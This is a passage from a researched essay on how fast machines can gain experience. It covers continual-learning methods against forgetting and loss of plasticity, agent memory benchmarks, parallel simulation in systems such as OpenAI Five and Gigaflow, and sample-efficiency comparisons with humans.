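The drawback is that developers have to keep the old data and go through more of it each time. According to Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the most common way to take in a lot of new data is the extreme version of this, in which developers discard the network and train another from scratch on everything. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. If a company did it every month for two years, and each month brought the same amount of new data, it would train on 1 + 2 + …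 + 24 = 300 months' worth of data to absorb 24 months' worth. A person couldn't relive their whole life every month, but a machine with fast enough hardware can go through all its stored data again, so forgetting is partly a problem of cost.

Another remedy protects the weights that matter most to old skills. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, the network minimizes:

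loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of F(i) × (w(i) − w*(i))²

Here w*(i) is the value of weight i after the old task, F(i) estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, F is positive for w and a but zero for b, so the lowest total is at w = 0.5 and b = −1.5, and the program can still play both games. The method works less well after many tasks, because most weights then matter to at least one task and few are free to change.

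Developers can also add capacity. Progressive neural networks (2016) freeze the old network and add a new one beside it for each task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources, attaching a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a clumsy way to turn one into a motorcycle repair manual.

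### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old skills, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, published experiments in *Nature* designed to separate this problem from forgetting.

Researchers turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks, in each of which a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. Before each new pair, they reset the output layer but kept the network's other weights. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, and the researchers didn't test the network on old pairs, so a falling score could only mean that it was getting worse at learning.

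The networks were up to 88 percent accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, and some did worse.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. It kept training on the old kinds, so it should not have forgotten them. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same kinds, as we would expect if earlier learning helps later learning. After about 40 kinds, it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

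The researchers also used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With constant friction between its feet and the floor, the ant improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time. Its environment had stayed the same, although its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from. Running the same training a thousand times faster would only have brought the collapse sooner.

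In such networks, some units (artificial neurons) start to output zero for every example. These "dead" units also get a gradient of zero, so their incoming weights stop changing and they may never recover. In one long series of tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to a quarter of the units died. The weights also grow, which tends to slow learning, and many of the remaining units duplicate each other. Some popular training tools made these problems worse. With Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, about 60 percent of the units died.

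The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent plus a slow replacement of units that do little. The program keeps a running score u of each unit's usefulness:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here h is the unit's current output. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Every so often, the program picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. Those zero weights also give the new unit the lowest score, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. Replacement is very slow, and in the 18-layer network the program replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 steps.

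This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the 100-object experiment. With a small penalty on large weights added, the ant also kept improving for all 50 million steps. That penalty alone kept the ImageNet networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Neural networks therefore do not inevitably lose plasticity.

It is less clear how much this loss affects the largest systems. The experiments took a thousand to ten thousand times more computation than training a single network, too much to repeat them with large language models. Dohare and colleagues also note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, and a language model trained in only a few stages might never reach the point where it starts.

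Sutton goes further, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the summary of *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with him and his former student Khurram Javed. The *Nature* experiments don't show this, since they either ignored old tasks or kept supplying the old data. Continual backpropagation could even cause some forgetting, because its usefulness score mostly reflects roughly the last hundred steps. A unit that matters only for a skill the network hasn't used recently may score low and be replaced.

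### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) have tried to deal with forgetting by changing how the network stores what it learns. *Nested Learning* compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, as Henry Molaison had after his surgery. The model's weights hold the distant past and its current input holds the present, but nothing passes from the input into the weights.

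They describe this as a choice between two extreme speeds. Attention, the part of the model that relates the tokens in its input to each other, responds to every new token and starts afresh with the next text. The feedforward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change again. Nested Learning fills in the speeds between them. It replaces a single feedforward block with a chain of blocks, each with its own chunk length C, and updates each block by this rule:

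- if the step number is a multiple of C, θ ← θ − (the sum of the gradient steps for the last C tokens);
- otherwise, θ stays the same.

Here θ stands for all the weights in the block. If one block has a C of 1,000 and the next has a C of 10,000, the first changes ten times for every change in the second. The fast block adapts quickly but soon loses what it learned, while the slow one retains information longer. When an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it, and later training can restore it. The method needs only moderate computation because few blocks are due for an update at any time. Developers can also start from an ordinary pre-trained model instead of training a new one.

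The researchers built this memory into a model called Hope, which also learns how to modify itself. But in a later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), some of them acknowledged that the arrangement only postpones forgetting. The blocks still have the same total capacity, and old knowledge is at risk whenever several of them update at once.

### A sleep phase

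The later paper gives the model periods in which it takes in no new data and reorganizes what it has. The first stage, memory consolidation, happens just before a fast block changes:

1. The program calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands, and the student has both the pending update and the new weights.
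4. It trains only the new weights until the student's predictions match the teacher's on text that the two have generated. It also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did, because the student otherwise tends to store knowledge without using it.
5. It applies the update and clears out the extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

In the checkers example, this is like freezing w and a, adding b, and practising on games the program generated from memory. It combines replay, protection and added capacity without needing to keep the original data.

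In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes several texts about something it recently read, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in at random. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model is rewarded for writing that text, so it gradually learns to write better training material for itself.

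Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method on questions about passages the model had studied but could no longer see. They trained on either one passage or 200 together:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training text | 46.7% | 43.2% |
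| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary training on 200 passages taught the model almost nothing it could use. Most of the improvement came from training the model on study material it wrote itself, which SEAL already did. The sleep method added only two or three points to that.

The evidence on forgetting comes from a translation test in which a model learned Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which had been in its training data. When an ordinary model had to learn both languages from its input, it translated almost as badly as if it had learned neither. Hope with three levels of consolidation did almost as well as when it had learned each language alone.

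That result is encouraging, but it covers only two languages, which is far less than years of varied work. The backbone models that the researchers name for their tests had between one and eight billion weights, far fewer than leading systems have. On a set of visual puzzles, the sleep method scored 80 percent against 72.5 for SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles, chosen after the researchers had removed ones that such models normally can't solve. The method also needs more weights after each sleep. The researchers suggest building in spare weights from the start and switching them on as needed, but these would eventually run out.

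### Agents that carry experience from task to task

Most deployed agents don't change their weights. They keep their history or notes in their input, which doesn't overwrite the model's old skills. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such agents improve with experience.

Their benchmark consists of six series of related problems, such as forecasting sales, playing poker and tracking which radio channels are in use. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and inconsistent units. For example, prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database's owner renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

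A strong model might do well on such problems without learning anything on the job. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They defined its gain as:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience, its gain is 15/60, or 25 percent. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its input, achieved 25.4 percent. These are the gains for two models with different kinds of memory:

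| What the agent keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notes it writes for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Facts that a program extracts and retrieves (Mem0) | 20.2% | – |
| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | – |
| A history that a coding agent shortens as it grows | 14.6% | 23.9% |

Elaborate memory systems mostly did worse than keeping the full history, although Mem0 matched it. The playbook system cost about $63 per run, more than three times as much as keeping the full history with the same model. More expensive models didn't reliably learn better. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 percent at half the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 6.2 percent.

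The agents often kept an early guess after feedback had shown it was wrong. GPT-5.4, when given its full history, also adapted within one version of a task but lost almost all of the benefit when the version changed. The earlier records were still in its input, so it had failed to use them. The agents clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but the best system hardly improved at poker, working on a large codebase or interpreting medical studies.

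AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues (2026), also measures whether experience carries over. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it as building controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, and evaluating both an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in different tasks. An agent with perfect memory can still fail to combine what it learned. A similar benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), gives agents five series of 100 tasks and compares their results with those of agents that do each task separately.

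An agent can experience something like forgetting even when its weights never change and it deletes nothing. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents repaired code over 12 rounds and saved skills as they went. The researchers kept the skills the same and changed only which kinds of task could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of task improved or harmed the agent's overall performance.

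### Whether the weights have to change

People disagree about whether any of this requires changing the weights after training. One side thinks good notes and a long enough input can replace it. An early example in their favour is *CLIN* (2023), an agent that kept updating a written memory while its underlying model stayed frozen. On simulated science tasks, it beat the earlier Reflexion method by 23 points. Its memory also raised its first-attempt score on new kinds of task by 13 points, and further updates added another 7.

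In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, set out this side's case before arguing against it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful, which suggests that learning on the job is essential. The argument is that a model might learn the job without any change to its weights if those six months of experience could fit into its input.

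Rough arithmetic suggests this isn't far-fetched. An employee who reads, hears and speaks 150 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 72,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens. Six months of working days is about 12 million tokens. The largest inputs that Transformer mentions are around two million tokens, or about four weeks of work. A sixfold increase would cover six months of words, but not what the employee sees.

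Patel doubts that capacity is the main obstacle. He takes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to mean that models trained on short inputs get worse when they have to work with long ones. He also thinks the approach can't scale, because the model has to store internal data for every token it keeps, and that data would grow with every user it learned from. People compress what they learn, which he believes helps them generalize. He estimates that AI companies spend 30 to 50 percent of their computation on running models for users, which does almost nothing to improve those models. What one copy learns in an office doesn't reach the other copies unless somebody adds it to the weights.

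The last point matters most to the argument for fast learning, because k in the formula counts only copies that pool their experience. Copies could also share written notes, but notes that help with one job can interfere with another, as the code-repair agents showed. But frozen weights have advantages. Transformer points out that if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its training.

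The best result on Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. This seems to count against long inputs, but it can't settle the dispute because Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights. The experiments with made-up codes suggest that a capable machine would need both stored records and skills in its weights.

Anthropic's researchers have been optimistic about continual learning. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 there was some evidence it "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

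Published work from late 2026 doesn't support Douglas's forecast. In June, Asawa and colleagues called continual learning in agents an open problem. On October 27, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static" while announcing a possible solution. A company might have made more progress than it has published, and the word "satisfying" in Douglas's forecast is open to interpretation.

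The forecast's failure may not matter much for what AI can do. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects simply scaling up present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform society even if they never learned continually. Even if both are right about AI's effects, the argument for fast learning still has a gap. A model with frozen weights can use its experience as long as the records fit in its input or somebody maintains its notes, but the experience becomes part of the model itself only when its developers retrain it.

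## How far fast hardware multiplies experience, and what that has produced

The argument for fast machine intelligence assumes that electronics lets machines gather experience far faster than living things can. People who make this argument often compare the speeds of biological and electronic parts. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the standard comparison from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, which is ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels 2.5 million times faster.

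Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system. A mind that ran ten million times faster than ours could live through a twenty-year childhood in about a minute, but no existing learner comes anywhere near that.

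### Neurons, clock ticks and tokens

The comparison is misleading because, as Good pointed out, the brain's cells all work at the same time. Bostrom adds that the brain can perform at most about a hundred steps in a row in under a second, so each step must do a lot.

Comparing total computation is fairer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and tried four ways of estimating the computation needed to do the brain's tasks. He put most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. Cotra drew on his analysis for her lifetime anchor.

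Carlsmith compared these figures with two computers of the time, a $10,000 graphics chip called the V100 and Japan's billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer. Dividing each computer's speed by the brain's gives the fastest it could run a human-level mind:

| Computation that matches a brain (FLOPS) | V100 (10^14 FLOPS) | Fugaku (4 × 10^17 FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 times human speed | 40,000 times |
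| 10^15 | 0.1 times | 400 times |
| 10^17 | 0.001 times | 4 times |

Even the best case in the table is far below ten million. The table also assumes that the software already exists and that only arithmetic limits the computer's speed. Carlsmith warns that memory is often the tighter limit. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

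Language models can be compared with people more directly, because both produce words. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.5 tokens a second. Commercial language models typically write a few dozen to a few hundred tokens a second, roughly ten to a hundred times faster than speech. At 100 tokens a second, a two-gigahertz processor runs through 20 million clock cycles per token.

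Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in one byte. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second can do the arithmetic for about 5,000 tokens a second. But for each token the chip also has to fetch all 100 gigabytes of weights from memory. If the memory delivers five terabytes a second, the chip can do this only 50 times a second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99 percent of the time. A hundred copies of the model writing different texts can share each fetch, which brings the total back up to 5,000 tokens a second. On hardware like this, running more copies is much easier than speeding one up.

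### Speed-up and copies

In the formula T = E / (s × k), the speed-up s and the number of copies k affect the time needed only through their product. Engineers can therefore choose the cheapest combination, and they have mostly chosen more copies.

An early example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2. Its developers ran the training games at about half normal speed, which let them run slightly more than twice as many games at once and so gather more experience overall (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

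Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of similar calculations at once, took this further. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation. Robot simulators usually ran on ordinary processors while the neural network ran on a GPU, and moving data between them could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own work. Rudin and colleagues used a simulator that also runs on the GPU, which let them simulate thousands of robots on one chip.

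Their main run used 4,096 simulated robots. Each took 24 steps between updates of the shared weights, there were 1,500 updates, and a step lasted 0.02 seconds:

24 × 1,500 × 0.02 = 720 seconds

Each robot therefore had only 12 minutes of experience, in a run that took just under 20 minutes. That makes s about 0.6, and with k at 4,096 the product is about 2,500. Together the robots gathered 34 days of experience, although each ran slower than real time.

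More copies can't always replace speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. Each simulated robot started again after at most 20 seconds, which is long enough for learning to walk. But if a lesson depended on finishing a year-long project, a copy running at 0.6 times real time would need 20 months, however many others ran beside it.

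### Pooling what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that pooling experience gives digital minds a great advantage over ours. People have to pass on what they know slowly, through language, because no two brains are wired alike. When identical networks pool what they learn, each copy usually computes a gradient from its own experience, and they all apply the average:

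w ← w − η × (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(k)) / k

Here g(i) is the gradient from copy i. If one copy's gradient would raise a weight by 0.04 and another's would lower it by 0.02, both copies raise it by 0.01. OpenAI Five averaged gradients this way across up to 1,536 GPUs, with nearly three million time steps of play in each batch.

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program sharing their memories, so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the last hour. An hour's delay would have been much too long for OpenAI Five, whose learning slowed significantly with a delay of even a few minutes. At first, its machines sent in their experience only after a complete game, by which time the weights had changed thousands of times, and gradients from this old data were "often useless or destructive". In the final system, the machines sent in short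 pieces of games and collected new weights about once a minute.

OpenAI Five also gained little from replaying old experience. When Berner and colleagues trained the program on each piece of data two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and using the data eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. A deep Q-network can reuse its experience that often because it is designed to learn from old actions. OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works best on data from the current version of the program, so it needed a constant supply of new games.

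### Where more copies stop helping

Averaging helps because one copy's experience is a noisy guide to how the weights should change. Once the average is accurate, experience from more copies mostly confirms it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes how the number of updates S depends on the batch size B, the amount of experience in each update:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

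S_min is the number of updates that training would take with an unlimited batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Since the total experience is B × S, it grows with the batch:

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum experience. At ten times the critical size, it takes only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum experience.

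So E increases when engineers add copies to enlarge the batch. Suppose each copy contributes a fixed amount to every batch, and k* copies together fill a batch of the critical size. The time needed is then:

T = (E_min / s) × (1/k + 1/k*)

For the invented checkers program, E_min was 5 million hours and s was 1,000. If k* is also 1,000, a hundred copies take 55 hours and a thousand take 10. A million copies still take slightly more than 5 hours, and adding more can't bring the time below 5. Getting below 5 hours requires a larger s or a smaller E_min.

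Harder tasks tend to have a larger critical batch size because more varied situations produce noisier gradients. *An Empirical Model* estimated a closely related quantity, the noise scale, at 10 million or more for the full five-player version of Dota. If that were the critical size, increasing the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps should make learning about 7.4 times faster. Berner and colleagues measured a speed-up of only about 2.5 times early in training, but suspected it would be larger later, when learning becomes harder. Even so, using eight times as many machines cut training from an estimated five months to two.

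Adding more walking robots also had diminishing returns. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the batch the same size, each robot took fewer steps between updates. Below about 25 steps, or half a second, learning suffered because the program had too little data on what followed from an action. Too few robots also hurt learning somewhat, because one robot's consecutive steps are nearly identical.

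The copies also need varied surroundings. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collision rates for simulated drivers tested among cars controlled by a simple driver model. The rate was 42.8 percent after training on 10 road maps, 5.8 percent with 1,000 and 3.2 percent with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8 percent, so the benefit had levelled off by then.

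### Go and Dota

Most of the best-known cases use self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. The advantage, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the opponents improve along with the learner, so the games get harder without anyone designing harder ones.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without imitating human games, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself, according to Carlsmith, and a larger version played 29 million. At one hour per game, 4.9 million games would take a person about 560 years without a break. AlphaZero then used the same approach to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. These programs became superhuman, but only at games with a few simple rules, where both players can see the whole board.

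Dota 2 is much closer to the messiness of ordinary life, since a game lasts about 45 minutes and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five learned from about two million time steps every two seconds, and each step covered 0.133 seconds of play. That makes s × k about 130,000, or more than 350 years of play per day. Since s was about 0.5, k must have been around 270,000, which fits the paper's description of "hundreds of thousands of instances". The scale varied over 180 days of training, but the total must have been tens of thousands of years of play.

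In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The developers had simplified the game by allowing only 17 of the 117 heroes, removing some items, and writing fixed rules for what to buy. The program also received lists of numbers describing the game instead of a picture, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for the project many times.

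OpenAI changed the program or the game about every two weeks and adapted the trained network each time instead of starting again. This saved a great deal of time, but the team later trained a new network from scratch in two months, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the adapted one. The adapted network's weakness resembles the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, although that network had also spent months on earlier versions of the game.

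### Driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to teach a program to drive. Their simulator, Gigaflow, built at Apple, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs, or about 360,000 times real time. In under ten days it produced 9,500 years of driving, or 1.6 billion kilometres. At their price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

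Nearly all of this again came from running many copies at once. A single network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, making decisions for about 2.6 million of them at a time. Dividing 360,000 by 2.6 million gives an s of about 0.14, so each road user was simulated at roughly a seventh of real-time speed.

The cars had to reach a destination without crashing, keep to their lanes and obey signals. To vary their behaviour, the program randomly changed how much each goal counted for each car, so that some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. The program also discarded up to 80 percent of the experience before training on it, mainly because it could learn little more from routine driving.

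One test shows how skill grew with experience. Several lanes of cars had to squeeze into one to get past an accident:

| Experience so far | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 10 years | Cars avoid collisions, but only those already on the right get through |
| 95 years | Cars sometimes merge from the far lane, but not reliably |
| 950 years | All the cars get through without incident |

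At 42 years per hour, the last stage came after about a day.

The finished program beat specialized programs on three driving benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real traffic, although its training included no human driving. In Gigaflow itself, it averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. This can't be fairly compared with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, because the simulated cars were all set to drive safely, shared the same network, and did not have to work out their surroundings from camera images. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any sensors on a real car could supply the information the simulated cars received. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to address this by training on simple simulated camera views, but driving simulators generally become slower as they become more realistic.

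Other researchers have had trouble getting equally good results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with different software, but the resulting drivers performed worse. The researchers had changed the training process, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that even 10^11 steps of self-play did not by itself teach drivers to cope with cars that drove differently. It attributes Gigaflow's success at this to random variation in what each car was rewarded for. If that is right, 9,500 years of driving among identical, polite cars would have taught the drivers much less.

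### Walking

Earlier robots that used information about the terrain to walk over difficult ground needed 82 to 120 hours of training in simulation. Rudin and colleagues trained one in less than 20 minutes, and in less than four for flat ground. The simulated robots progressed through levels with increasingly high steps and steep slopes. Those that completed the hardest level went back to a random one, partly to keep the network from forgetting what it had learned earlier. The trained network could then walk a real robot up and down stairs, though the researchers had to lower its top speed because its map of the ground was imperfect.

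Two-legged robots are harder to train because they fall over more easily. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, to train simulated humanoids to walk on rough ground while being pushed. Unlike OpenAI Five, their programs reused stored experience many times. Taking more gradient steps for each simulation step usually sped up training, because simulating rough ground was often the slowest part. With four larger GPUs and 16,384 simulated robots, they also trained a humanoid to copy human movements, and the real robot could perform a dance lasting more than two minutes.

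Such short runs also speed up the researchers' work. Turing expected an experimenter to try one child machine after another, and a week fits about 500 runs of 20 minutes but only one of 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues used this speed to try many versions of their method and remove unnecessary parts.

These are the main cases together, with s × k calculated from the published figures:

| System | Experience | Time and hardware | s × k | Result |
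|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017, historical) | 4.9 million games | – | – | Superhuman at Go |
| OpenAI Five (2019, historical) | Tens of thousands of years | 180 days of training, up to 1,536 GPUs for the updates alone | About 130,000 | Beat the Dota 2 world champions under restricted rules |
| Four-legged robot (2021, historical) | 34 days | Under 20 minutes, one GPU | About 2,500 | Walked on stairs, including on a real robot |
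| Gigaflow (2025) | 9,500 years | Under 10 days, eight GPUs | About 360,000 | Best scores on three simulated driving benchmarks |
| Humanoids (2025) | Thousands of robots at once | 15 minutes, one GPU | – | Walked on rough ground despite pushes |

### A disputed speed record

Claims about simulator speed need checking. In December 2024, researchers released Genesis, a simulator for training robots. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported that Genesis could produce up to 43 million frames per second in simple simulations. The test ran 30,000 copies of a robot arm on one RTX 4090. Each copy produced about 1,400 frames per second, or 14 times real time, and the rest of the 430,000-fold speedup came from running the copies in parallel.

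Stone Tao, a robotics researcher, examined the test and objected that the arm was motionless for most of it. His criticism deserves some caution, because he is the lead author of a competing simulator, which he, Xiang and colleagues present as the fastest of its kind in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*. But the code was public, so anyone could check it. Other readers noticed that a speed comparison on the project's website used a setting called hibernation, which appears to skip the calculations for objects that have stopped moving.

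A motionless arm is a poor test, because detecting and handling contacts takes up much of a robot simulator's time. Rudin and colleagues found that their simulation ran twice as fast once the robots had learned not to fall over, partly because fewer of their parts were touching the ground. The Genesis developers later published a longer set of timings and the scripts to repeat them. These tests included gripping a ball or a cube while the arm shook. The original figure may well be accurate for the scene measured, but we can't tell from it how quickly a robot could learn a useful task. It counts only simulated frames, while the figures for Gigaflow and the four-legged robot include the time spent learning from those frames.

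### What the successful cases have in common

Every system in the table learned in a fast simulator with well-defined rules. For Go and Dota, the simulator was the game itself. The driving and walking simulators only approximated the world, and their designers added random noise, friction or pushes so that the programs wouldn't rely on the simulator's details being right.

Each system also had a clear score, often designed with a lot of human help. OpenAI Five received rewards for collecting resources as well as for winning, and its developers chose these rewards using their knowledge of the game. Rudin and colleagues' robot had a reward with nine parts, including one for taking longer steps. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have been in versions of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Drivers usually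 all want to avoid a crash, so Gigaflow is good evidence that self-play can work outside such games, although it still had a precise definition of good driving.

The learners were also small. Gigaflow's network had six million weights, and OpenAI Five's had 159 million. Eight of the GPUs that Gigaflow used can together perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If a learner instead needed 10^15 FLOPS, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, those eight GPUs could run at most two or three copies in real time. The product s × k would fall from 360,000 to about 2.5, even if simulation and training took no computation.

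Enough hardware could make up the difference. Running 360,000 such learners in real time would take about 180,000 chips that each perform 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and companies now build data centres of that size. But if each learner needed 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, it would take 18 million chips. Nobody can estimate how far fast hardware would multiply a generally intelligent machine's experience without knowing how much computation the machine needs for each second of experience.

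None of these systems became generally intelligent. A network with 9,500 years of driving experience can't play checkers, and more driving wouldn't teach it to. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in enough parallel copies. Even if they are right, someone still has to write the simulator and choose how to score each new skill.

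## How much experience a machine needs

One way to estimate E is to compare a machine with a person. Suppose a person takes twenty years to become a competent adult and a machine needs R times as much experience. The machine then takes:

T = 20 years × R / (s × k)

If s × k is a million, T is about a week when R is 1,000. When R is a million, T is twenty years, which is no faster than a person. Estimates of R range from about 1 to several million, depending on the skill and on what counts as experience.

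### Two hours of Atari

The deep Q-network practised each Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at 60 frames per second. The professional games tester whose scores it had to match had practised each game for about two hours. R, the ratio of the network's practice time to the tester's, is therefore about 460, and the network still did worse than the tester in many games.

Researchers have since turned the two hours into a standard limit. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets 400,000 frames, slightly less than two hours, to learn each of 26 games. EfficientZero, the program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human scores on average under this limit. It plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The benchmark puts random play at 0 and the human score at 1:

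normalized score = (program − random) / (human − random)

EfficientZero's mean was 1.90 and its median 1.16, but a few games raise the mean. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) lists EfficientZero's Breakout score as 414, against 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play. That is 14.3 on the normalized scale, which accounts for more than a quarter of the mean. In Alien, EfficientZero scored 809 against the human's 7,128, or 0.08 on the same scale. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games, and the program that *Bigger, Better, Faster* introduced did so in 12. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) also claims superhuman performance within two hours.

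So R is now about 1 or less in roughly half of these games. The programs also started with random weights, while the tester already knew what balls and ladders do. If we count from birth, the tester needed far more experience than the programs did. But each program learned only one game in its two hours, and the tester could do much more than play Atari.

Like experience replay, EfficientZero's planning uses extra computation to learn more from each frame, so a faster chip can lower R as well as raise s.

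### A childhood of words

Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to close this gap, train a model on at most 100 million words. The organizers offer a ready-made collection that includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles.

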